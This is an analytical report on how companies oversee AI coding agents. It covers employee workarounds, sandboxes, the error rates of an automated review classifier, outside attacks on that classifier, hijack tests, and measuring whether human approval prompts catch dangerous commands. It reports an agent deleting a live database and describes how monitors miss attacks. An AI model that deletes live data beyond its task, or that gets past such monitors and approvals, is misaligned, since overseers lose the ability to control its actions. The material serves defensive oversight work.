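Under a ban, c is zero and the gap stays at 0.75, because the model defines its baseline as a ban without technical controls. The equation has no term for employees who obey the ban or for those who start hiding what they do. Bello and Hastings say that the model shows directions, not measured effects. It supports the modest claim that a memo alone doesn't enforce a ban, but it doesn't cover a ban backed by blocked websites.

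Surveys don't settle the question either. Two-thirds of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey had used AI at work while believing that policy forbade it, but the survey can't show how many more would have done so without a ban. A better test would compare similar companies with and without a ban, or the same company before and after one, but there seems to be no such study of AI tools at work.

The best evidence on enforcement is older and concerns computer logins. *Digital Desire Paths* (Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann, 2024) follows a dispute between a car manufacturer's IT department and its engineers. The engineers moved between several secured workstations and found it tedious to log in each time, so they logged in every morning and stayed logged in all day. The IT department then required them to insert their company ID card as well as enter a password. Engineers discovered that a card they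 had reported lost kept working for some time, so they got a replacement and left the old card in the machine.

IT staff began to walk round the offices, confiscate cards from unattended workstations and summon the owners to explain themselves. This stopped most of the engineers. But some of those who switched machines most often kept leaving their cards in, and broke or cut them so that nobody could see them in the slot. The remaining workarounds were therefore harder to find, and an inspector who saw an empty slot could report a workstation as secure when anyone could use it. Wiesche and colleagues give no counts, so it isn't clear whether the company ended up safer overall.

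A ban on AI tools could easily have the same mixed effect. Cautious employees would stop, while those who depended on the tools most might move to a personal laptop, where the company's detection software doesn't run. Enforcing a ban also means monitoring employees, and Canale and Soulis point out that in France an employer with at least 50 staff must consult the works council before it introduces such monitoring. They recommend running their detector silently at first, so that the company can count false alarms and finish its list of approved tools before it interrupts anyone. Even then, employees may start to dismiss a notice that appears after every hourly scan.

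Bans work better when they are narrow and the system enforces them. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic explains that a user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This keeps her from approving the action by absent-mindedly clicking "allow". Such a ban also blocks little useful work, because few legitimate tasks require an agent to send passwords outside the company.

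### Absorbing

City planners sometimes wait to see where people wear tracks across the grass, known as desire paths, and then pave them. Wiesche and colleagues apply the idea to software, where designers can learn from users' workarounds and change the system accordingly. Their example of success is a hospital where physicians took patient records home. It appears to be the same hospital that Röder and colleagues studied, since the numbers and roles of the interviewees match, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

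The hospital first disabled the USB ports and made anyone who wanted one reopened sign a form accepting the risk. Physicians switched to email, which the IT department couldn't block because the hospital needed it for everything else, and couldn't usefully filter because physicians also used their accounts for research. Meanwhile, the physicians had begun marking sensitive or prominent patients as "VIP" in a field of the records system, and had more or less agreed among themselves to leave those records at the hospital. The IT department accepted this arrangement, and the conflict ended.

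Wiesche and colleagues count this as a success because physicians stopped inventing new workarounds and the risk of a serious leak fell, although the researchers didn't measure that risk. Taking records home still broke the privacy policy. Physicians could still email an ordinary patient's file to a home computer, and he might reasonably object that the compromise protected celebrities rather than patients like him. The hospital came close to tolerating the workaround, adding a safeguard only for the cases most likely to embarrass it.

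Wiesche and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how the organisations were run, since power in the hospital was spread among many people while the car manufacturer relied on rules and hierarchy. The comparison covers only one organisation of each kind, so other explanations fit just as well. The outcomes may have differed because the hospital's IT department had run out of things it could block, while the manufacturer's could still send inspectors. Neither case shows what would have happened if the manufacturer had offered its engineers a faster login.

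Workarounds can also reveal a mistake in the official process. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations* (Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen, 2020) traces nine workarounds at a media company, an auditing firm and a university. At the media company, a new system notified IT staff whenever an employee left, and they deleted the person's account. Often the employee had only moved to another subsidiary, so IT had to create a new account. Staff therefore began to deactivate accounts instead of deleting them. Their workaround showed that the human resources and IT departments meant different things by a "leaver", a problem that stricter enforcement of the process would not have fixed.

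Workarounds spread when colleagues saw or heard about them. The organisations then redesigned the process, redesigned the software, tried to prevent the workaround or ignored it. Wolf and colleagues argue that a workaround can become official practice if the organisation has a suitable way to govern the change. Without such governance, the workaround may spread just as widely, but nobody will have checked whether it is safe.

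A company that finds an unapproved tool can phase it out, replace it, or keep it under the IT department or the business unit. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2021), which Canale and Soulis cite, examined 27 shadow IT systems. From 35 interviews across several industries, it identified six combinations of circumstances and mechanisms that led to these outcomes.

If the billing bug is gone, the company can delete the nightly script that an employee's agent wrote to check for double charges. If the check is still useful, the IT department could build an official version, or adopt the script and give it its own identity with narrow permissions. The finance team could also keep the script, provided that a named person is responsible for it and the IT department knows what it can access. Keeping it in finance preserves the knowledge of the people who wanted the tool, but relies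 on someone there to notice when the script goes wrong. The case for deletion is stronger if the script calls a language model and issues refunds by itself.

Officially adopting a workaround takes time and requires employees to be candid about it. Amazon's engineers argued in an open forum before the company made Claude Code available, so its leaders knew what people wanted. Employees who fear punishment for using an unapproved agent won't tell the company about it. But if a company approves every popular shortcut, its policy will simply permit what employees already do and provide no protection.

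### Anticipating workarounds before launch

Designers needn't wait for people to wear a path. Alter (2015), in *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds*, proposes that they look for likely workarounds while they can still change the system cheaply. Ordinary design methods assume that people will follow the official process. Alter's method assumes that they may not, and has six steps:

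1. Name the work, for example "correcting billing errors with a coding agent".
2. Summarise it on one page, covering its customers, results, activities, participants, information and technology.
3. List the obstacles people could meet, with the help of a checklist of common ones such as built-in delays and unnecessary authorisations.
4. For each obstacle, list plausible workarounds, such as skipping a step, using different information or having someone else do the task.
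5. Judge each workaround by whether it gets the task done, how likely management is to notice, and how it affects the employee and people further along.
6. Decide whether to change the design.

In the billing case, the test database may not contain the customers whose payments failed. The developer can officially request access to live data, but that takes two days. She could finish today if she instead ran the agent under her own login or copied live records to her laptop. Management probably wouldn't notice either, but copying the records would put customers' details on a machine that the company doesn't protect. The designers might therefore supply a regularly updated copy of recent failures with the names removed. That would take some work in advance, but the developer would then have no reason to try either workaround.

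The fifth step distinguishes this from an ordinary list of risks because designers have to consider the workaround from the employee's side. If the workaround is quick, useful and hard to detect, they should expect people to use it regardless of policy. Alter doesn't want designers to prevent every workaround. They may decide that one is the best response to a rare obstacle and teach it to new staff.

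Alter accepts that nobody can foresee every workaround, and in 2015 he had yet to build and test a prototype of the supporting software. The proposal is sensible, but there is no evidence so far that it works better than asking a few experienced employees what workarounds they would use. Agents also make the fourth step harder, because an agent that meets an obstacle may find a workaround that neither the designers nor the developer had thought of.

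### Redesigning with sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files, network addresses and other resources that somebody has allowed. If the billing agent works in a sandbox with the code and a test database, it can run any Python program without an approval prompt, because no program there can reach the payment system. The developer can work without interruption, which is what she wanted from her blanket allow rule, and the company no longer depends on her to read each command.

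Anthropic reportedly found that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. This doesn't show that accidents fell or that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts approved more of what they should have refused.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since somebody must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A developer whose agent can't download a package can work around the restriction by giving the sandbox more permissions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, observe that such permissions tend to accumulate and that products offer no principled way to reduce them. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted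 a live database, and they report that its sandbox had allowed it to write to live systems during a development task. With a sandbox, the important human decision is what the agent can access, rather than whether to approve each command. People make that decision less often and can take more care over it, but one mistake exposes far more.

### Redesigning with automated review

Companies can use automated review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, for the many tasks that can't stay in a sealed environment. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, since the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier analyzes it again at greater length. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives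 the reason and looks for a safer approach.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier's fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones in a small set of real cases. Adding the longer look cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, much as a developer does when she saves an allow rule, but unlike her, it measured the increase in misses.

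Auto mode also addresses the workaround of writing overly broad allow rules. When a developer switches it on, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, such as the blanket rule for Python, and restores it when the developer leaves the mode. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. According to Anthropic, the classifier has since blocked something in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions. The number of engineers who still use bypass mode is not reported.

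Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4 per cent under auto mode and 6.3 per cent under manual approval. The comparison is weakened because users chose their own mode, and also because the safety systems may have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all six and 94 harmless sessions under manual approval, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6 per cent. If auto mode sessions ran longer and so contained more that looked suspicious, the systems might flag all six and 244 harmless ones, and the share would be 2.4 per cent. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the amount of harm was the same. Nothing suggests this happened, but only the rates of serious harm among all sessions could rule it out.

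Outside testing gives some support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent in a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Auto mode can also shift work to other people. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Those users may already have been more productive. But if auto mode caused the increase, their colleagues have about a quarter more changes from them to review, and reviewers were already short of time.

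Enterprise customers have had to choose auto mode themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans and hoped to do the same for enterprise customers within about a month. As of 22 October it had not, and it said it would email their administrators before the change. Administrators can already make auto mode the default for a whole company or turn it off. The delay gives companies time to decide which actions they still want a person to approve.

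### Replacing human oversight or repairing it

One objection to automated review is that it gives up on human oversight instead of fixing it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, and they argue for keeping people involved. A request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to settle what the agent may do. Only the user knows some of the missing information, such as which risks she would accept, so a better model can't supply it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. But if the user limits the agent to one folder, a computer can enforce that limit exactly.

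They also appeal to industry practice. They found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products asked people to approve actions and none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That argument is already dated, because auto mode's classifier checks whether the user authorised each action, and it has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August. OpenAI's Codex also has an automated review mode.

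Anthropic partly addresses the worry about attackers by hiding the agent's own messages and everything it reads from the classifier, so that neither planted instructions nor the agent's justifications can influence the classifier's decisions. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models in bypass mode, so the tests show little about what the classifier added.

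The argument from missing information is stronger, and Anthropic's results support it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but hadn't said that it could overwrite the project's history. Hiding what the agent reads also deprives the classifier of information it needs to check the agent's actions. If the developer asks the agent to refund the customers who paid twice, the classifier sees her request and the agent's command but not the payment records, so it can't tell whether the agent picked the right customers.

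Wang and colleagues describe users as "OK-button machines" and want to change approval prompts so that automated filters handle the clear cases and people judge the rest. Replacing the human check seems right for routine commands. Paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so little real oversight is lost when developers no longer click through routine prompts.

Auto mode doesn't yet divide the work quite as Wang and colleagues propose. It returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The agent may also ask the user directly after a block. In both cases, the person is brought in because the agent is stuck, whether or not the decision is important. A refund script that the classifier classifies as authorised would run without anyone seeing the amounts. To repair human oversight, the company would have to send that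 one action to the developer every time, with the customers and sums in plain language, and give her time to check them.

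## How to measure whether oversight works in practice

Even if the company sends every refund to the developer with the customers and amounts listed in plain language, it still won't know whether she stops the incorrect ones. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, because a company's accounts depend on many small checks by busy people.

### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2201* has auditors test the design and operating effectiveness of the important controls behind a company's financial statements. To test design, auditors check whether the control would prevent or detect a serious error if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, they check whether the control operates as designed and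 whether the people performing it have that competence and authority.

For an approval prompt, the evidence of design might be a screenshot of the prompt and a policy requiring developers to approve shell commands. Some prompts would fail even a test of their design. A request to run setup.py doesn't show what the file will do, so a competent developer who follows the policy could still approve something harmful.

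Evidence that oversight works has to come from real decisions. An auditor could take 60 agent actions from the past quarter that required a prompt under the policy, and check whether each prompt appeared, who answered it, how quickly, and whether the answer was right.

The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually provide. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough, yet much of what companies know about their agents comes from it. For example, executives say they are confident they can see which AI tools are in use, and developers say they read prompts carefully. Approval logs are documents that can be inspected, but each entry shows only that somebody clicked. To perform the control again, an engineer who doesn't know the original decision would review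 the same command and decide whether to allow it.

This works less well when dangerous actions are rare. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a random sample of 60 has only about an 11 per cent chance of containing one or more. The engineer and the developer would agree on nearly everything, and the company would learn little about how people handle commands they ought to refuse.

Under the auditing standard AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails. But auditors judge a weakness by the error it could reasonably let through, whether or not one has happened yet. So a company can't defend an approval prompt that nobody reads by pointing out that no agent has deleted anything so far.

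### A rough estimate

A simple calculation shows how much an approval prompt might achieve across a whole company:

E = a × p × d

Here a is the share of agent activity in approved tools, p is the share of that activity with approval prompts switched on, and d is the chance that a person stops a dangerous action when a prompt displays it. If dangerous actions are spread evenly over all agent activity, E is the share of them that people stop at a prompt.

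Suppose a is 0.6, a number invented for illustration. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which suggests 0.75 for p, and Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, which gives 0.136 for d. E is then 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.136, or about 6 per cent. Out of 100 dangerous actions, 40 would happen in unapproved agents and 15 in the approved agent with prompts off. People would see prompts for the other 45, approve 39 and stop six.

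The 6 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for any one company, because the value for a is invented and the other two values come from different populations. The value for p comes from Claude Code's users in general, including hobbyists, while d comes from testers on machines that weren't theirs.

The value for p is also a share of sessions, but the formula requires a share of actions. People may well use bypass mode for their longest jobs. If each bypass session contained three times as many actions as any other session, only half of all actions would occur outside bypass mode, and E would fall to about 4 per cent. Allow rules also remove prompts from other sessions, so 0.75 is probably too high.

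The three factors may also be related, so multiplying them gives the right answer only if the company measures each one within the group selected by the previous one. Suppose half the staff use the approved agent with prompts on, and the other half use an unapproved agent with no prompts. If the company estimates p by surveying all staff, it will get 0.5 for both a and p, and conclude that a quarter of agent activity passes a prompt. The true share is half, because everyone using the approved agent has prompts on. The company can also overestimate its oversight. If the developers who turn off prompts are the ones with access to live systems, the prompts cover a smaller share of the danger than of the activity.

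Finally, E describes only one control, the approval prompt. A sandbox might contain an action that a person approved, or a colleague might spot the fault in review. If later checks caught 40 per cent of what the prompts missed, the prompts and checks together would stop about 44 per cent of dangerous actions. AS 2201 lets auditors give credit for such compensating controls only if they are precise enough to catch a serious error, so a reviewer who approves changes without reading them would not count.

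### Which factor to improve first

Despite these problems, the formula is useful for comparing remedies. The table starts from the values above and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Starting value | E if the factor rises by 0.1 | E if the factor were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, activity in approved tools | 0.6 | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| p, prompts switched on | 0.75 | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| d, dangerous actions stopped | 0.136 | 10.6% | 45% |

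The chance of stopping a dangerous action matters most by far. A company that moved every employee to the approved agent and switched on every prompt would still stop only 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, because people would approve the rest. If it kept a and p the same but replaced the person's answer with a check as good as Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, it would stop about 40 per cent.

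At the starting values, bringing everyone into approved tools would raise E by only four percentage points. Once d has risen to 0.89, the same change would raise E from 40 to 67 per cent. It therefore makes sense to fix the check before putting much effort into getting people to use it.

The effort needed to raise each number also matters. An administrator can raise p in an afternoon by disabling bypass mode, while teaching people to recognise dangerous commands might take months and not work. But disabling bypass mode may improve oversight less than the rise in p suggests, because developers who would rather not see prompts will probably answer them carelessly, which lowers d, or switch to an agent the company doesn't control, which lowers a.

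### Measuring activity in approved tools

A company can use logs to count its approved agent's actions. Activity in unapproved agents is harder to count. The company can look for those agents and ask people about them, but each method gives only a partial count.

Inventories and scanners both miss some agents. Canale and Soulis found in their tests that about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. Repeating the scan helps. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans in a working day would find the agent on 96 days out of 100. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since every scan could miss an agent that runs for five minutes at lunchtime. Canale and Soulis also cite a security vendor's estimate that companies' security programmes detect roughly a third of the AI their organisations use. Even a scan that finds an agent doesn't show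 how much work the agent does, which a measure of oversight requires.

Anonymous surveys can cover agent use on personal laptops and phones, where the scanner doesn't run. They measure amounts less well, because few people know what share of their agent's actions took place in each product. Employees may also doubt that a survey is anonymous, especially in a small team. Naming particular products should help, since many people are unsure what counts as an agent, and so should asking only about the past week.

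The two methods are more informative together. If scans find unapproved agents on 10 per cent of a department's laptops but 25 per cent of its staff report using one, the company has some idea of how much its scanner misses.

### Measuring whether prompts are on

Settings data are the easiest to collect. The company can record which mode each session uses and which allow rules each developer has saved. A better measure is how often a prompt appeared for the agent actions that required one under the company's policy. This also accounts for developers who start a session with prompts on and turn them off partway through.

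Such a figure goes out of date quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of users with an allow rule for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026. An annual audit could miss most of a change that fast. AS 2201 treats tests over a longer period as stronger evidence, which supports tracking p continuously. A more basic problem is that settings can't show whether anyone read the prompt.

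### Planting test cases

The most direct way to measure d is to show people a harmless command that looks dangerous and see whether they stop it. A company could repeat Anthropic's experiment with its own developers during their ordinary work to get a figure for its own staff instead of relying on one from paid testers.

The test should run at random times. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a company that always ran its test first thing in the morning would probably overestimate how well its oversight works. The test should also include some harmless commands that look odd, to measure false alarms.

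Small samples give only a rough answer. If developers stopped 7 of 50 planted commands, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent. If they stopped 27 of 200, the range would narrow to between 9 and 19 per cent. A company with 200 developers could get the larger sample by planting one command per developer per quarter, which would barely increase the number of prompts they answer. AS 2201 notes that it takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works, and even the smaller sample would show that most dangerous commands get through.

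Planted tests can give misleading results. The fake commands may be easier to spot than real ones, and colleagues will tell each other what they look like. AS 2201 requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable, and companies should vary their fake commands for the same reason. People may also read more carefully because they know that tests happen. That would be welcome, but a month of good results would then be weak evidence of how carefully people read once the tests stop.

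The same method can test other controls. To test access limits, a security engineer can have the agent try to open the live payment records with its usual credentials, which should fail. To test human review, someone can put a known fault into a change to the billing code, provided they block the merge if the reviewer approves it. To test the logs, the company could have an agent do something harmless that ought to look suspicious and time how long anyone takes to ask about it.

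Who runs the tests also matters. AS 2201 bars auditors from relying on the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. A manager whose bonus depends on her team's output shouldn't grade the team's approvals, and a vendor's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

### When measurement drives people away

All these methods involve watching employees, which could make workarounds harder to see. No study seems to have tested this for AI agents, so it is an inference from how people have reacted to other controls, such as the engineers who broke their ID cards so that inspectors wouldn't notice the cards in the machine.

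The effect could look like progress. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 agent users work in the approved agent and 40 use other agents on company laptops. After the company starts scanning the laptops, 20 of the 40 move to personal devices that it cannot scan. The company now sees 80 users, 60 of them in the approved agent. If everyone does the same amount of work, its figure for a has risen from 60 to 75 per cent, even though nobody has switched to the approved agent. The 20 who moved are working on machines with less protection than before.

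Staff should have less reason to hide what they do if the company keeps test results separate from discipline. It could tell them that it plants test commands, explain each person's result to them straight afterwards, and give managers only totals for large groups. If it punished people who failed, they would have a good reason to switch to an agent without tests. An anonymous survey run by outsiders would help check whether any improvement is real. With only group totals, the company couldn't single out a developer who approves everything, but if most people miss most of the planted commands, finding her would not solve much.

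### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. The rules divide responsibility between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, such as employers, who use it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. A provider must design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system. Nearly all of these requirements concern what the system makes possible. A product with clear prompts, a stop button and a warning about over-reliance could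 meet many of them even if its users approved everything without reading it.

A regulator could still argue that nobody "effectively" oversees a system whose prompts people habitually ignore. Article 14 also extends oversight to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Reflexive clicking is foreseeable, but a court would have to decide whether it legally counts as misuse. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deadline, for example, comes from the employer rather than the provider.

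The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the auditor's terms, this covers whether the right people perform the control, but Article 26 contains no explicit duty to test whether those people catch mistakes. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart is at best evidence of how oversight is designed. The logs would be more useful, because an auditor could sample decisions from them.

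### Which agents the European rules cover

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include hiring, decisions on promotion and dismissal, and credit scoring, so an agent that filters job applications would normally qualify. The list does not include ordinary coding or customer refunds, so the billing agent is probably not high-risk.

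The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. A company that used an AI system to score how carefully each developer answers approval prompts might therefore be deploying a high-risk system, even though the agent being overseen is not high-risk. A simple script that counts approvals probably wouldn't qualify, since the Act doesn't treat all software as AI.

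General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that several agents feeding one decision system would count as a single system.

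The guidelines also note that a deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A workaround could therefore give a company obligations it never planned for, for example if a recruiter uses the company's coding agent to rank applicants. It is unclear, though, how a court would treat a use the company had not approved.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports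 that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. That standard covers quality management, so companies still have no official standard for effective oversight.

One duty already applies to the billing agent because it covers AI systems in general. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this duty, so companies now need only take measures to support those employees' AI literacy. A training course might satisfy it even if nobody reads prompts more carefully afterwards.

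### Singapore's framework and the auditor's claim

Singapore's framework for agentic AI has been available since January 2026 and covers ordinary workplace agents, including coding agents. But it is guidance, and the ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says it recommends measures to organisations.

The framework goes further than the European articles on how oversight operates. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises the framework's advice on automation bias as setting checkpoints for human approval, with regular audits and real-time monitoring. The framework also suggests tracking rejection rates and response times, which reflect how people handle approval prompts. These measures would reveal some rubber-stamping, but they don't show whether anybody would stop a dangerous action.

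Singapore has since added a starter kit for testing agents, which checks things such as which tools an agent used and what data it accessed (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The kit does not test the person supervising the agent. The government is also reviewing its safeguards, so firmer rules may follow (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). For now, Singapore recommends checking how oversight works in practice but does not require it, while the European rules will be binding but do not expressly require such a check.

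Some companies may face a firmer requirement under older financial reporting rules. If the company using the billing agent is listed in the United States and the agent's refunds are large enough to distort the accounts, an auditor working under AS 2201 may need to test whatever control is supposed to stop wrong refunds. If that control is the developer's approval, the auditor will want more than a policy and a screenshot as evidence that her approvals stop wrong refunds.
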